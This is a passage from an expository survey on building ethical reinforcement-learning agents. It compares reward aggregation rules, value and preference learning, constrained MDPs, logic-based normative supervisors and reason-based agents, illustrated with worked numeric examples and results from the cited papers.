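Maximin does depend on the zero, because it compares levels and so ranks −0.3 for rest below 0.2 for safety. If the designer judged rest against a noisier ward and raised all its scores by 0.6, the lowest score of the fast lane would become 0.3, and maximin would select it. Maximin also uses only the worst score. This protects the value that fares worst and, applied to single steps, would reject the norm under which the robot hits a patient. But on a real ward, almost any norm allows some path on which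 somebody gets hurt, so every norm might have the same lowest score.

Other rules fall between these two. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes one that sorts an option's scores from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight. The paper discusses it as a way to treat people fairly, but it also works for values. With weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 it selects the fast lane, as the sum does, but with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 it selects the marked route. Another rule in the paper multiplies the scores and takes a root of the product. Changing the units of one value then doesn't affect which option is selected, but the scores must be positive, because two negative ones would multiply to a positive number.

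A strict ranking of the values needs no common scale because it depends only on which option is better for each value. Changing units or zero points therefore doesn't affect the choice. The drawback is that safety always comes first, which here means choosing the option with the worst score for rest to gain 0.2 in safety.

The Pareto rule requires the weakest assumptions because it compares scores only within each value, but it also rules out the fewest options. If the hospital added a column for cost and the unmarked route were the cheapest, the rule would keep all four options.

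## Learning values from people

The scores in the hospital's four sets of norms were made up, and the designer of a real robot would also have to choose scores. The definition of a moral value requires the scores of the action-evaluation function to lie between −1 and 1 and their signs to fit the norms, but it doesn't settle whether picking up a piece of litter scores 0.3 or 0.6. The difference matters when a robot has to choose between good deeds. Suppose that helping a lost visitor scores 0.8 and that the robot has time either for this or for picking up two pieces of litter. Ignoring discounting, the robot helps the visitor if each piece of litter scores 0.3 and picks up the litter if each scores 0.6.

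The alternative is to infer the scores from people, either by watching what they do or by asking them to compare behaviours.

### Watching and asking

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent searches for the best behaviour under a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an unknown reward from behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour is the best or nearly the best for that reward. Preference-based learning fits a reward to a person's judgements about which of two behaviours is better.

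An example from Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, helps to compare the two. A driver can take either of two routes, which score as follows for two values:

| Route | Efficiency (time) | Sustainability (fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 |

Suppose we know these scores but not how much the driver cares about each value. Let efficiency have the weight w and sustainability 1 − w. If the driver takes the highway, inverse reinforcement learning infers that the highway has at least as high a weighted sum:

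−2.1w − 1.2(1 − w) ≥ −1.8w − 2.0(1 − w), so w ≤ 0.8/1.1 ≈ 0.73

Someone who cares only about fuel would make this choice, and so would someone who cares twice as much about time as about fuel (w = 0.67). Further trips narrow the range of possible weights only if they involve different trade-offs. The inference is harder when the scores are also unknown, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Behaviour also reveals little about the options a person rejects. If someone always chooses a over b and c, those choices don't show which of b and c they consider worse.

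With preference-based learning, one can ask about b and c directly. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the total scores A and B of two behaviours into a strength of preference for the first:

y = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

If the scores are equal, y is 0.5. For efficiency, the city route gets y = 0.574 against the highway. Taking ln(0.574/0.426) recovers the difference between the two scores, about 0.3. An answer that only names the better route shows which score is higher but not by how much. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore want people to say how much better one behaviour is, for example by rating both on a scale.

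Comparisons give information only about the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to both totals leaves y unchanged, so a designer cannot tell from the answers whether a behaviour promotes a value or only demotes it less than the alternative does. The Barcelona group's ethical reward depends on this distinction because it includes positive scores and ignores negative ones. To use learned scores in that reward, the designer still has to decide where to set zero.

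### MORAL: demonstrations plus questions

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines learning from demonstrations with learning from preferences. Several experts demonstrate how to behave, and inverse reinforcement learning derives one reward function from each expert's demonstrations. While the agent trains on a weighted sum of these rewards, one person compares pairs of its behaviours, and the system adjusts the weights to fit the answers. It selects pairs for which either answer would rule out many of the weightings still under consideration.

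One test used a small grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The agent had a hand-written reward for using the extinguisher and learned a reward for rescuing people from 50 demonstrations. After 25 comparisons, it rescued 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 of its 75 steps on the fire. A method that learned one reward from 1,000 comparisons rescued 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps on the fire. This second method was at a disadvantage because it used neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward.

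In a larger grid, the agent could deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, and it broke any vase it stepped on. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, but both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues then tried to corrupt an agent that used only the two learned rewards, by always preferring the behaviour that broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer. Both rewards discouraged breaking vases, and their weights could not be negative, so no combination of them could encourage it. However, when the agent also had a hand-written reward for deliveries, it broke more vases as the weight on that reward increased, because enough deliveries could outweigh the learned penalty for breaking vases.

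All the demonstrations and answers came from simulated experts. The learned rewards correspond to individual experts rather than named values such as safety, so a designer can see how closely the agent follows the second expert but not how far it serves safety.

### What a value means and how much it matters

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep the named values and learn what each one means in practice separately from how much it matters to each person. They assume that members of a society roughly agree on the meaning but differ in the importance they give it. First, people compare behaviours with respect to one value at a time, and a neural network learns scores for that value that reproduce the comparisons. Then inverse reinforcement learning estimates each person's weights by adjusting them until the best policy for the weighted sum of the scores takes each action in each state about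 as often as the person does.

With a weighted sum, the more important value does not always determine the choice. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway at −5.4, and so takes the highway even though it is slower. Under a strict ranking with efficiency first, the same driver would take the city route.

They tested the method in two simulated worlds. In one, a firefighter in the burning building has to balance professionalism against proximity. The other, Roadworld, models part of Shanghai's road network, where drivers choose routes based on sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

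| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| States | 400 | 714 |
| Pairs of behaviours for learning the scores | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| New pairs ranked correctly, learned scores with true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| New pairs ranked correctly, learned scores and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |

The weights learned for the firefighters were off by at most 0.002. In Roadworld, the learned policies chose equally good routes, but some weights were quite wrong. One driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the algorithm inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Faster roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so a driver in a hurry looks like one who cares about the environment. The error does no harm as long as the agent stays on these roads, but in a city where the fast roads use more fuel, it might choose routes the driver would reject.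 The firefighters' weights were probably easier to infer because the firefighters acted partly at random and took better actions more often, so how often they took each action reflected how strong their preferences were, whereas the drivers always took their best route.

These results come from nearly perfect information. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues computed the comparisons, including their exact strengths, from hand-written scores that served as the ground truth. For the second step, they gave the algorithm the agents' complete policies instead of a sample of their behaviour. They did not compare the method with any other, and they say it is unclear how far the results carry over to real data.

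### A policy for each group

The Barcelona group's value system contains a single ranking, so people who disagree must agree on one before the agent can learn. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) avoid this by sorting people into groups with similar weights and learning a separate policy for each group. Everyone still shares the same scores for each value.

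Each person compares pairs of behaviours on every value and also overall. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best reproduce their overall comparisons, then adjusts the weights and the common scores to fit the answers. It repeats these two steps while an agent learns a policy that takes the weights as an input, so it can behave differently for each group. Periodically, the algorithm asks some of the people about behaviours the agent has just tried, because scores that fit the old comparisons might be wrong for behaviour that nobody has judged yet.

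To decide how many groups there should be, the algorithm tries to minimise

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

Representativeness is the average share of a person's overall comparisons that their group's weights reproduce. Conciseness is the share of pairs on which the two most similar groups disagree. The formula therefore favours groups that fit their members and differ from one another, and it emphasises fit more.

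Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on the burning building, with 15 simulated people and five sets of weights, and on the self-driving car that has to balance achievement, safety and comfort, with 28 people and 14 sets of weights. They compared it with two other methods. An earlier method by some of the same researchers forms groups from a fixed set of comparisons. PbMORL learns a policy for any weights but forms no groups, so they matched each person afterwards to the best of a list of evenly spaced weights. As a reference, they also trained an agent on the true scores. The last column shows the most that anyone, whatever their weights, could lose by using the best of the groups' policies instead of the best reference policy.

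| World and method | Groups | Comparisons reproduced | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, earlier method | 2 | 91.5% | 46.7 |
| Firefighters, PbMORL | 2–4 | 92.2% | 1.24 |
| Firefighters, new method | 4–5 | 96.8% | 0.17 |
| Car, earlier method | 1–5 | 77.1% | 18.6 |
| Car, PbMORL | 5–9 | 89.0% | 1.78 |
| Car, new method | 4–6 | 90.8% | 1.52 |

The new method is clearly better for the firefighters. In the car world, it reproduced slightly more comparisons than PbMORL, and its advantage on the largest loss is small compared with the variation between runs. But it learned the meaning of safety much better, ranking 88% of pairs correctly by safety, compared with 75% for PbMORL. The extra questions matter because the earlier method's scores reproduced most of the comparisons but, as its losses show, led the agent to bad policies. The groups were hard to tell apart even with the new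 method, since the two most similar ones disagreed on only about 5% of pairs in either world.

Separate policies suit decisions that mainly affect the person making them, such as choosing between a fast and a comfortable route. They do not help when people have to share the result. If a ward has one robot at night, the patients cannot each have their own policy for when it may switch on the lights. Similarly, the weight a car's owner gives to safety affects pedestrians. The method would give a group that cares little about safety a car that gives safety little weight, because it has no norms to set a minimum for everyone. It also allows people to disagree only about how important a value is. If some think fairness means equal shares and others think it means a fair return for what one contributes, the common scores will misrepresent at least one side.

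### Can behaviour reveal a norm?

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue that inverse reinforcement learning alone cannot teach a machine to be moral. Their simplest example is a shop with a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to the customer. A thief who gets caught loses 100. Apart from a tiny penalty for time spent in the shop, buying the trinket yields 30 and stealing it yields 60 − 100p, where p is the chance of getting caught. Stealing therefore yields more than buying if p is below 0.3, and a machine that learns from customers who steal for this reason will learn to shoplift.

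Learning from well-behaved people has the opposite problem, because they do not demonstrate what is forbidden. Arnold and colleagues point out that norms exist partly to spare us the experience of certain actions. A hospital robot that never sees a nurse enter a storeroom cannot tell whether entering is prohibited or merely pointless. Even a robot that learned the right action for every situation would not know the reason for it, so it could not explain itself or recognise when the reason no longer applied.

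Their third argument is mathematical. Suppose a robot carries medicine from the pharmacy through a corridor to the ward, then returns the same way. In the corridor, the right direction depends on where the robot came from. If the state records only the robot's location, no reward that depends on the current state, the action and the next state can teach it this. For any such reward, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the corridor, and that action is wrong half the time.

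Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested a similar case. In it, a robot should care for a patient if and only if the patient's most recent signal gave consent, but the state shows a signal only at the moment the patient gives it. They ran a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm 500 times on demonstrations of correct behaviour. In every run, the resulting robot acted wrongly in 30% to 70% of steps.

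Defenders of reward learning can reply that the state should include the patient's last signal. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that a designer who knows which parts of the past matter practically knows the norm already and does not need to infer it. Recording the entire past would not work either, because the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not generalise. This answer is strong for learned norms but weaker against the hand-written formalism. That formalism's rewards also depend only on the current state and action, but its designer already knows the norm and can add to the state whatever the norm requires.

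Other researchers have tried to make the learning itself more sensitive to norms. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a version of inverse reinforcement learning in which different norms apply in different contexts. For example, a privacy norm applies when a household robot is about to enter a bathroom that someone may be using. In the language of signatures, this amounts to learning preconditions.

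Preference-based learning addresses the objection about forbidden actions more directly, because people can judge behaviour that nobody engages in. A designer can show them a simulated robot that knocks over a patient and ask how it compares with one that arrives late. But the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a norm that must never be broken, because y would have to be exactly 1 and the difference between the scores infinite. A difference of 5 gives 0.993 and a difference of 10 gives 0.99995, so people's answers would hardly distinguish a serious wrong from an absolute prohibition. In both cases the agent learns a finite penalty, as it did with the vases. The hand-written formalism also uses finite penalties, but its designer knows which of them stand for norms and can raise the ethical weight until no optimal policy incurs them.

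Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat norms as part of the environment instead of representing them. Breaking a rule may lead to punishment if someone notices, so a norm influences the agent only through the expected punishment, as with the customer in the shop.

The critics have their own method for learning norms from behaviour, called norm inference. It looks for a short formula in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "after p, always q until r". The demonstrators must obey the formula much better than an agent acting at random would. In principle this method could find the rule about consent, but Kasenberg and colleagues did not try it on that problem, and they admit that the search would take a long time. They did test it on a grid in which the demonstrators followed random rewards and no norms. An agent that obeyed the inferred "norms" often collected almost as much reward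 as the demonstrators. They count this as a success because the method can predict behaviour even when its assumptions are false, but it also means that the method finds norms where there are none. If people always walk on the left, their behaviour alone does not show whether they are following a rule or a habit.

Arnold and Scheutz have since become less confident in their own position. In *Extended Norms* (2022), they suggest that neither learned preferences nor explicit norms may be enough for robots that work among people.

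### Whose opinion do the scores record?

Hand-written scores can be criticised as recording only their author's opinion. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a penalty should be −10 and not −50, and list the Barcelona group's 2023 paper on several values among those that set such numbers by intuition. That paper does set its rewards this way, such as −10 for hitting a pedestrian, but it uses an algorithm to compute the weights. Rigley and colleagues also note that papers on self-driving cars have used collision penalties ranging from −10 to −1,000.

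To see how much the numbers in a reward matter, Rigley and colleagues simulated drones that deliver emergency aid, fly over wildlife or carry a defibrillator to a patient. For each task, they built five grids and compared five hand-written rewards with one based on a mathematical model from the relevant field, such as a formula for how survival after cardiac arrest falls with time. Results varied considerably among the hand-written rewards. The best sometimes matched or beat the model-based reward, but on average the hand-written rewards did worse. The difference was greatest for wildlife, where the drone trained with the ecological model disturbed no animals in any grid.

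The comparison favours the models, because Rigley and colleagues largely judged the drones by the same formulas that had trained one of them. The models also still depend on the designer's opinion. For disaster relief, the reward multiplies predicted deaths, people affected and financial damage, on the assumption that all three are equally important. In every task, the designer also sets the reward of 50 for reaching the destination by hand. There are medical formulas for predicting how many patients survive a delay, but no comparable scientific formula for how uncivil it is to leave litter in the street.

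Asking people would replace one person's opinion with many, but the designer would still choose which values to name, whom to ask and which features of a situation the learning algorithm can take into account. The experiments with learned rewards described here have not tested the main advantage of asking people, because the answers came from programs that followed scores a researcher had written. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, however, have tried their grouping method on real data about single decisions, and they cite user studies that derive scores for the four principles of bioethics in healthcare.

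## Constraints and logical rules in place of rewards

Hand-written and learned scores both affect the agent through its reward. The main alternative among formal approaches leaves the task reward unchanged and restricts which policies the agent may follow.

### A limit on costs

A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with one or more cost functions, each of which has a limit. A cost function gives every action in every state a number. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay within the limits:

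maximise V₀(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for every cost i

Here V₀ is the expected return from the individual reward, Cᵢ is the expected discounted sum of the i-th cost, and bᵢ is its limit. In the single-agent civility game, suppose that hitting the neighbour costs 1 and everything else costs nothing:

| Policy | Individual return | Expected cost | Return from praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
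| Regimented | 1.43 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 | 0.24 |

With a limit of 0, the agent may follow either of the last two policies, and it chooses the regimented one because that policy gets it there sooner. A penalty for hitting would need a weight above about 6.5 to have the same effect, and that minimum would change with the reward for arriving, while the limit would stay at 0.

Like a threshold, a limit above 0 lets the agent act unethically some of the time. If the limit were 0.1, the agent could follow the unethical policy on one day in five, chosen at random, and raise its individual return to 2.08.

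A limit on an expected cost also does little to restrict any single run. Suppose a hospital demands that no trip jolt a patient more than twice. An expected cost of at most two would allow trips with four jolts as long as enough other trips had none. *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (2024) deals with criteria like this one, which apply to whole paths, and argues that the Barcelona group's approach cannot express criteria that do not translate into rewards. In this example, both approaches work if the state includes a count of the jolts, because the designer can then prohibit the third one. The same paper points to constrained Q-learning, which enforces hard constraints even during training, whereas an agent that learns from penalties still has to make mistakes at that stage.

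### Can constraints put ethics first?

The cost limit produces the regimented policy, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the agent to take the garbage to the bin. They hold that constrained Markov decision processes cannot express an ordering like theirs, which puts ethics before the agent's task.

If a designer added a second limit requiring a return from praise of at least 0.24, the agent would learn the ethical policy. However, the designer would have to know that 0.24 is the most the agent can collect. A requirement of 0.2 would let the agent follow the regimented policy on a third of the days, and no policy could meet a requirement of 0.25. The claim therefore holds for a single problem whose limits the designer must set in advance.

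Solving two problems in sequence supplies the missing number:

1. Find the highest return from praise among policies that break no norm. Here it is 0.24.
2. Among the policies that break no norm and reach this return, find the one with the highest individual return.

When an ethical policy exists, the solutions to the second problem are exactly the ethical-optimal policies. Constraints can therefore express the ordering after all.

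The sequence works in two cases where the weighted reward fails. The street-cleaning robot that could collect praise by trespassing stays out of the garden, because the first problem allows only policies that break no norm. The other robot, which can pass a sleeping patient at any speed, stops, because only a speed of zero gets the highest score for being considerate.

An agent can also learn in this order without a designer solving the problems first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms for doing this and proves that they converge to the best policies under the ranking.

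Solving the problems in sequence is less convenient than using a single reward, because the designer has to control how the agent learns. If the designer overestimates the highest return from praise even slightly, the second problem has no solution.

### Moral principles as tests on policies

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, generalise the idea of a constraint. They object to putting ethics into the reward because small changes to a reward can change behaviour unpredictably, and because a single reward forces the designer to convert task and ethics into a common unit. Their system keeps the two apart. A decision model describes the task, an "ethical context" contains the morally relevant information, and a moral principle ρ labels each policy as moral or immoral. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected return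 that passes the test:

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

They give three simplified versions, each named after an ethical theory:

- **Divine command theory.** The designer lists forbidden states. A policy passes if it has no chance of entering any of them.
- **Prima facie duties.** These are duties that can conflict and outweigh one another. Neglecting a duty incurs a penalty that depends on the duty and the state. A policy passes if its expected total penalty is within a tolerance.
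- **Virtue ethics.** The designer supplies examples of how a moral exemplar behaved. A policy passes if every action it takes matches what the exemplar did in the same state.

In the civility game, forbidding all states in which the neighbour has just been hit produces the regimented policy, while using an exemplar who always takes the garbage to the bin produces the ethical policy. The version with duties is a constrained Markov decision process with a single cost for all breaches, so a tolerance of 3 may allow one grave breach or several small ones.

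Svegliato and colleagues call the performance an agent loses by following a moral principle the price of morality. Measured from the start of the civility game, the unethical policy's return is 4.67 and the regimented policy's is 1.43, so the regimented policy loses 3.24, or 69% of the unethical policy's return. The ethical policy loses 87%.

They tested the three versions on a simulated car that had to cross a city quickly. Each road had an 80% chance of light pedestrian traffic and otherwise had heavy traffic. The car saw the traffic, then chose to drive at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour below or above it. The version with duties gave a small penalty for driving slowly in light traffic and a larger one for driving too fast for the traffic. The table shows the price of morality on three routes.

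| Principle | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: speeding | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Forbidden: speeding, and driving at the limit in heavy traffic | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16% | 17% | 24% |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 12% | 12% | 21% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Exemplar: cautious driving | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Exemplar: also avoids highways and crowded places | 41% | 94% | 30% |

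The second and sixth rows are identical, although one set of requirements forbids driving too fast for the traffic and the other allows only what a cautious driver does. The two sets differ over driving slowly in light traffic, which a car trying to arrive quickly never chooses. The results therefore measure how strict each set of requirements is, and are little evidence about the theories the versions are named after. With a tolerance of 9, the car used its allowance by sometimes speeding on the first road.

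Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make the car meet a moral requirement. The car could drive too fast for the traffic at most once per trip on average, and could never speed in heavy traffic. Each expert solved the problem once by changing the reward and once by specifying duties. Every policy made with duties met the requirement and was as fast as it allowed, while most of those made with rewards either broke the requirement or were slower than necessary. Development took 24 minutes on average with duties and 45 with rewards.

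The difference is large, but the task suited the second method better. "At most once on average" is already a limit on an expected cost, so the experts could enter it almost directly as a tolerance. To express it as a penalty, they had to guess how large the penalty should be, because they had no algorithm such as ethical embedding to compute it. A requirement such as "take the garbage to the bin if you can" might have suited rewards better.

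Knoks and Slavkovik raise a more basic objection to a related method, in which an agent learns constraints from demonstrations and then pursues a task within them. They argue that one cannot call the agent's policies morally right or wrong, because there is no moral reward function on which to base that judgement. Svegliato and colleagues can answer that their principle evaluates policies directly. But it only passes or fails them, so it cannot rank two permissible policies by how much good they do.

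### A theorem prover as judge

A constraint still requires the designer to say which actions in which states are wrong. For rules as intricate as traffic law, this is most of the work. Emery Neufeld and colleagues at TU Wien leave it to a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules. Their "normative supervisor" originally filtered out forbidden actions just before the agent acted. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld uses it during training instead. At each step:

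1. The supervisor lists the facts that are true in the current state and adds the norms.
2. The theorem prover derives everything that follows from them.
3. If the conclusions include a prohibition of the agent's action, the agent receives a penalty of 1.

The norms are written in defeasible deontic logic, in which new facts can overturn a conclusion. Some rules hold without exception, some hold unless something overrides them, and a third kind, called defeaters, can only block other rules. A priority relation decides between rules that conflict. The logic also has "counts-as" norms, which define terms. For example, a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To apply these rules, a car also needs the norms that turning right counts as proceeding and that coming within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

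Neufeld tested the method on a small version of the video game Pac-Man with one ghost on a 5-by-3 grid. The player earns 500 points for eating all the food and loses 500 if the ghost catches it. After eating a special pellet, the player can eat the ghost for another 200 points. One norm obliges the player to be benevolent. Two others state that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games, with or without the supervisor filtering their actions.

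| Training | Filter during tests | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| With penalties | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| With penalties | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter alone prevents violations but ruins the agent's play. Svegliato and colleagues criticise such filters as short-sighted, because they react only to the next action. In Neufeld's example, a car learns that a road is private only when it reaches the gate and then has to turn back, although it could have taken another route from the start. Penalties during training let the agent plan ahead, but an agent trained this way still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. With the filter added, nearly all of these violations disappeared and the agent won slightly more often, so most of them were avoidable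 and the policy learned from penalties was still some way from ethical.

A larger maze with two ghosts required replacing the table with an approximation. An agent that ranked compliance strictly above its task stayed at its starting point, where it could not violate any norm. An agent that used a weighted sum instead won 92% of its games and ate 0.034 ghosts per game.

### Exceptions

In defeasible logic, unlike in a signature, a permission can override a prohibition. For the hospital robot, the designer could write:

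- night ⇒ must not enter the ward
- emergency ⇝ may enter the ward

The second rule is a defeater. In an emergency at night, it stops the prover from deriving the prohibition, so the robot incurs no penalty for entering the ward. In the logic, each new exception, such as one for fire alarms, requires only one new rule with the right priority, whereas in a signature it means changing the precondition of every norm that keeps the robot out of the ward.

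Neufeld tested this by permitting Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost. With no other change to the norms, the agents trained with penalties went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game. In the larger maze, the permission at first had no such effect, because the agent's approximation counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing blue from orange, so the agent could not tell when the permission applied. Once the approximation counted the two colours separately, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

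When one norm overrides another, the agent receives no penalty for violating the overridden norm. This seems right for a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. Neufeld concedes that it may be wrong when the agent caused the conflict, because the agent then has no incentive to avoid such conflicts.

### Duties after a violation

Some contrary-to-duty imperatives apply only after another duty has been violated. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it fails, ought to place an order. Laws contain many such duties, some of which fall on someone other than the offender. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) cites a provision about the bodies that assess AI systems. If such a body fails in its obligations, the authority that appointed it must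 restrict, suspend or withdraw the appointment.

In the civility game, suppose that a neighbour hit by garbage falls over and that the agent can spend the next step helping. The logic can state both duties:

- ⇒ must not hit
- has hit ⇒ must help

A signature can imitate the second rule if the state records the hit and "help" is available only in the state that follows. With the 2022 penalties and γ = 0.7, the ethical returns are:

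| Behaviour | Ethical return |
|---|---|
| Does not hit | 0 |
| Hits, then helps | −1 |
| Hits, then walks on | −1 − 0.7 = −1.7 |

After a hit, the agent needs three more steps to arrive. Walking on gives an individual return of −1 − 0.7 + 0.49 × 20 = 8.1, and helping first gives −1 + 0.7 × 8.1 = 4.67. The agent therefore prefers to help if the ethical weight is above the difference of 3.43, as the usual weight of 7.1 is. Helping should not earn praise, though, or the agent might start to gain reward by knocking people over.

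A limit on costs gives less guidance here. The best policy under a limit of 0 never hits anyone, so it never reaches the state after a hit. The method of Svegliato and colleagues calculates how often the agent takes each action in each state, which does not determine an action for states the agent never visits. But a real agent may hit someone by accident, so the designer would have to treat the state after a hit as a possible starting point and set a separate limit there for failing to help. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposes a similar check for trained agents, which puts the agent in a state where it has already broken a duty and verifies what it ought to do from there.

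The harder case is a secondary duty that applies at the same moment as the first. For example, the agent ought to wait, but if it does not, it ought to push the garbage gently instead of hurling it. Neufeld admits that the supervisor cannot handle this. It is built on the assumption that the agent can take only one action at a time, so the duty to wait strictly implies that pushing and hurling are both wrong. This conclusion defeats the duty to push gently, and both actions incur the same penalty. Neufeld considers graded penalties as a remedy, and the 2020 signature already has them.

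### Learning which reasons defeat which

Neufeld's agent learns to obey norms that someone has written down in full. Lisa Dargasz's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, lets an agent learn its norms and their priorities from corrections. It builds on the philosopher John Horty's account of reasons as default rules. Each rule leads from a fact to an obligation unless a stronger reason defeats it.

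Dargasz's agent has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. It may push people off the bridge if it collides with them, and people also fall into the water by themselves. Two reasons are relevant:

- someone is on the bridge → do not push anyone off
- someone is in the water → rescue them

The agent starts with no reasons. When it does something wrong, a "moral judge" tells it which obligation it violated and which fact created that obligation. If this reason is new, the agent adds it to its list. In either case, the agent ranks the reason above those it has just acted on. If two reasons conflict and the agent has not yet ranked them, it chooses between them at random. The judge could be a person, but in the experiments it was a program that put rescue first.

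The agent carries out its obligations using a filter that removes actions that would push someone off the bridge and a separately trained policy that takes control for rescues. Dargasz separates the two because constraints suit duties to refrain better than duties to act. For example, if someone in the water can neither drown nor get out, the agent ought to help eventually, but no finite delay proves that it has broken this duty.

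As in Pac-Man, the filter can cause trouble for an agent trained without it. In a version with two bridges, one blocked by a person, such an agent kept trying to cross the blocked bridge once the filter was active, and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. An agent trained with the filter took the other bridge and delivered every time.

Dargasz also compared the agent with one trained by ethical embedding in the same world, over 1,000 episodes each:

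| | Learned reasons | Ethical embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes with a rescue | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent pushed someone in exactly the 44 episodes in which it treated its two obligations as conflicting. The obligations were actually compatible, since the other agent learned that it could wait one step for the person to leave the bridge and still reach the swimmer in time. They conflicted for the reason-based agent because it represented the duty to rescue as a duty to take the fastest route.

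The agent trained by embedding earned a reward for a rescue, so it learned where people fall in and waited there for an accident before delivering its parcel. The reason-based agent often delivered the parcel before anyone fell in, so it had fewer people to rescue.

The ranking of reasons also ignores probabilities. Dargasz placed the reason-based agent 1,000 times in a situation where one person was drowning and another stood in the way on a bridge, with a 50% chance that each collision would push the person on the bridge into the water. The agent followed the same ranking whether the person already in the water had a 10% or 30% chance of drowning at each step. At 10%, it pushed 456 people off the bridge and succeeded in 761 rescues. At 30%, it pushed 450 and succeeded in only 413. Dargasz defends ignoring the odds on the grounds that the judge did not know them, but accepts that information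 about them could be morally relevant.

### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Severity of a breach | Exceptions | Good acts beyond duty | Guarantee | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms and scores as rewards | separate penalties, 2020 version only | in preconditions | rewarded | optimal policies are ethical if an ethical policy exists | penalty for a named norm |
| Cost limits | size of the cost | in the cost function | only as a required minimum | best policy within the limits, if any policy meets them | which limit applies |
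| Moral principles | only in the version with duties | in the ethical context | only by copying an exemplar | best policy that passes the test, if any does | a named state, duty or example |
| Defeasible logic with penalties | same penalty for every breach | separate rules | none | optimal policies incur the least penalty, given a suitable weight or ranking | a derivation from the norms |
| Learned reasons | ranking only | stronger reasons | none | obeys its reasons only as well as its networks have learned to | the reasons it acted on |

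The last column gives the best argument for logic and reasons. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), which develops the reason-based approach further, points out that the agent's inferences are also justifications, since they show which considerations it weighed and how it settled conflicts between them. A Q-learning table shows only that one action has a higher expected return than another. But an explanation of why the agent had a duty does not always explain how it acted on that duty. Dargasz's judge and agent accepted the same reason, but the judge expected the agent to stay off an occupied bridge. The agent had learned only to avoid collisions, and it stepped onto the bridge.

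A designer could combine some of these strengths, because Neufeld's penalties take the same place in the agent's reward as the normative reward R_N. The theorem prover would determine when a norm applies and when an exception holds, and the evaluative reward R_E would be added for good deeds. If the agent optimised for compliance first, then praise, then the task, praise could not outweigh a violation. The designer would still have to write the norms and choose the scores.

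## Moral theories, virtues and written principles

A designer could derive norms and scores from a moral theory. Under utilitarianism, for example, the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, while under deontological theories, whether an action is right depends mainly on whether it complies with certain rules. But philosophers disagree about which theory is correct, and a designer who chooses one also commits the agent to that theory's least plausible implications.

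### A reward for each theory

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) let an agent take several moral theories into account. Each theory has its own reward function and a credence, which is the designer's degree of belief in it. The credences add up to 1.

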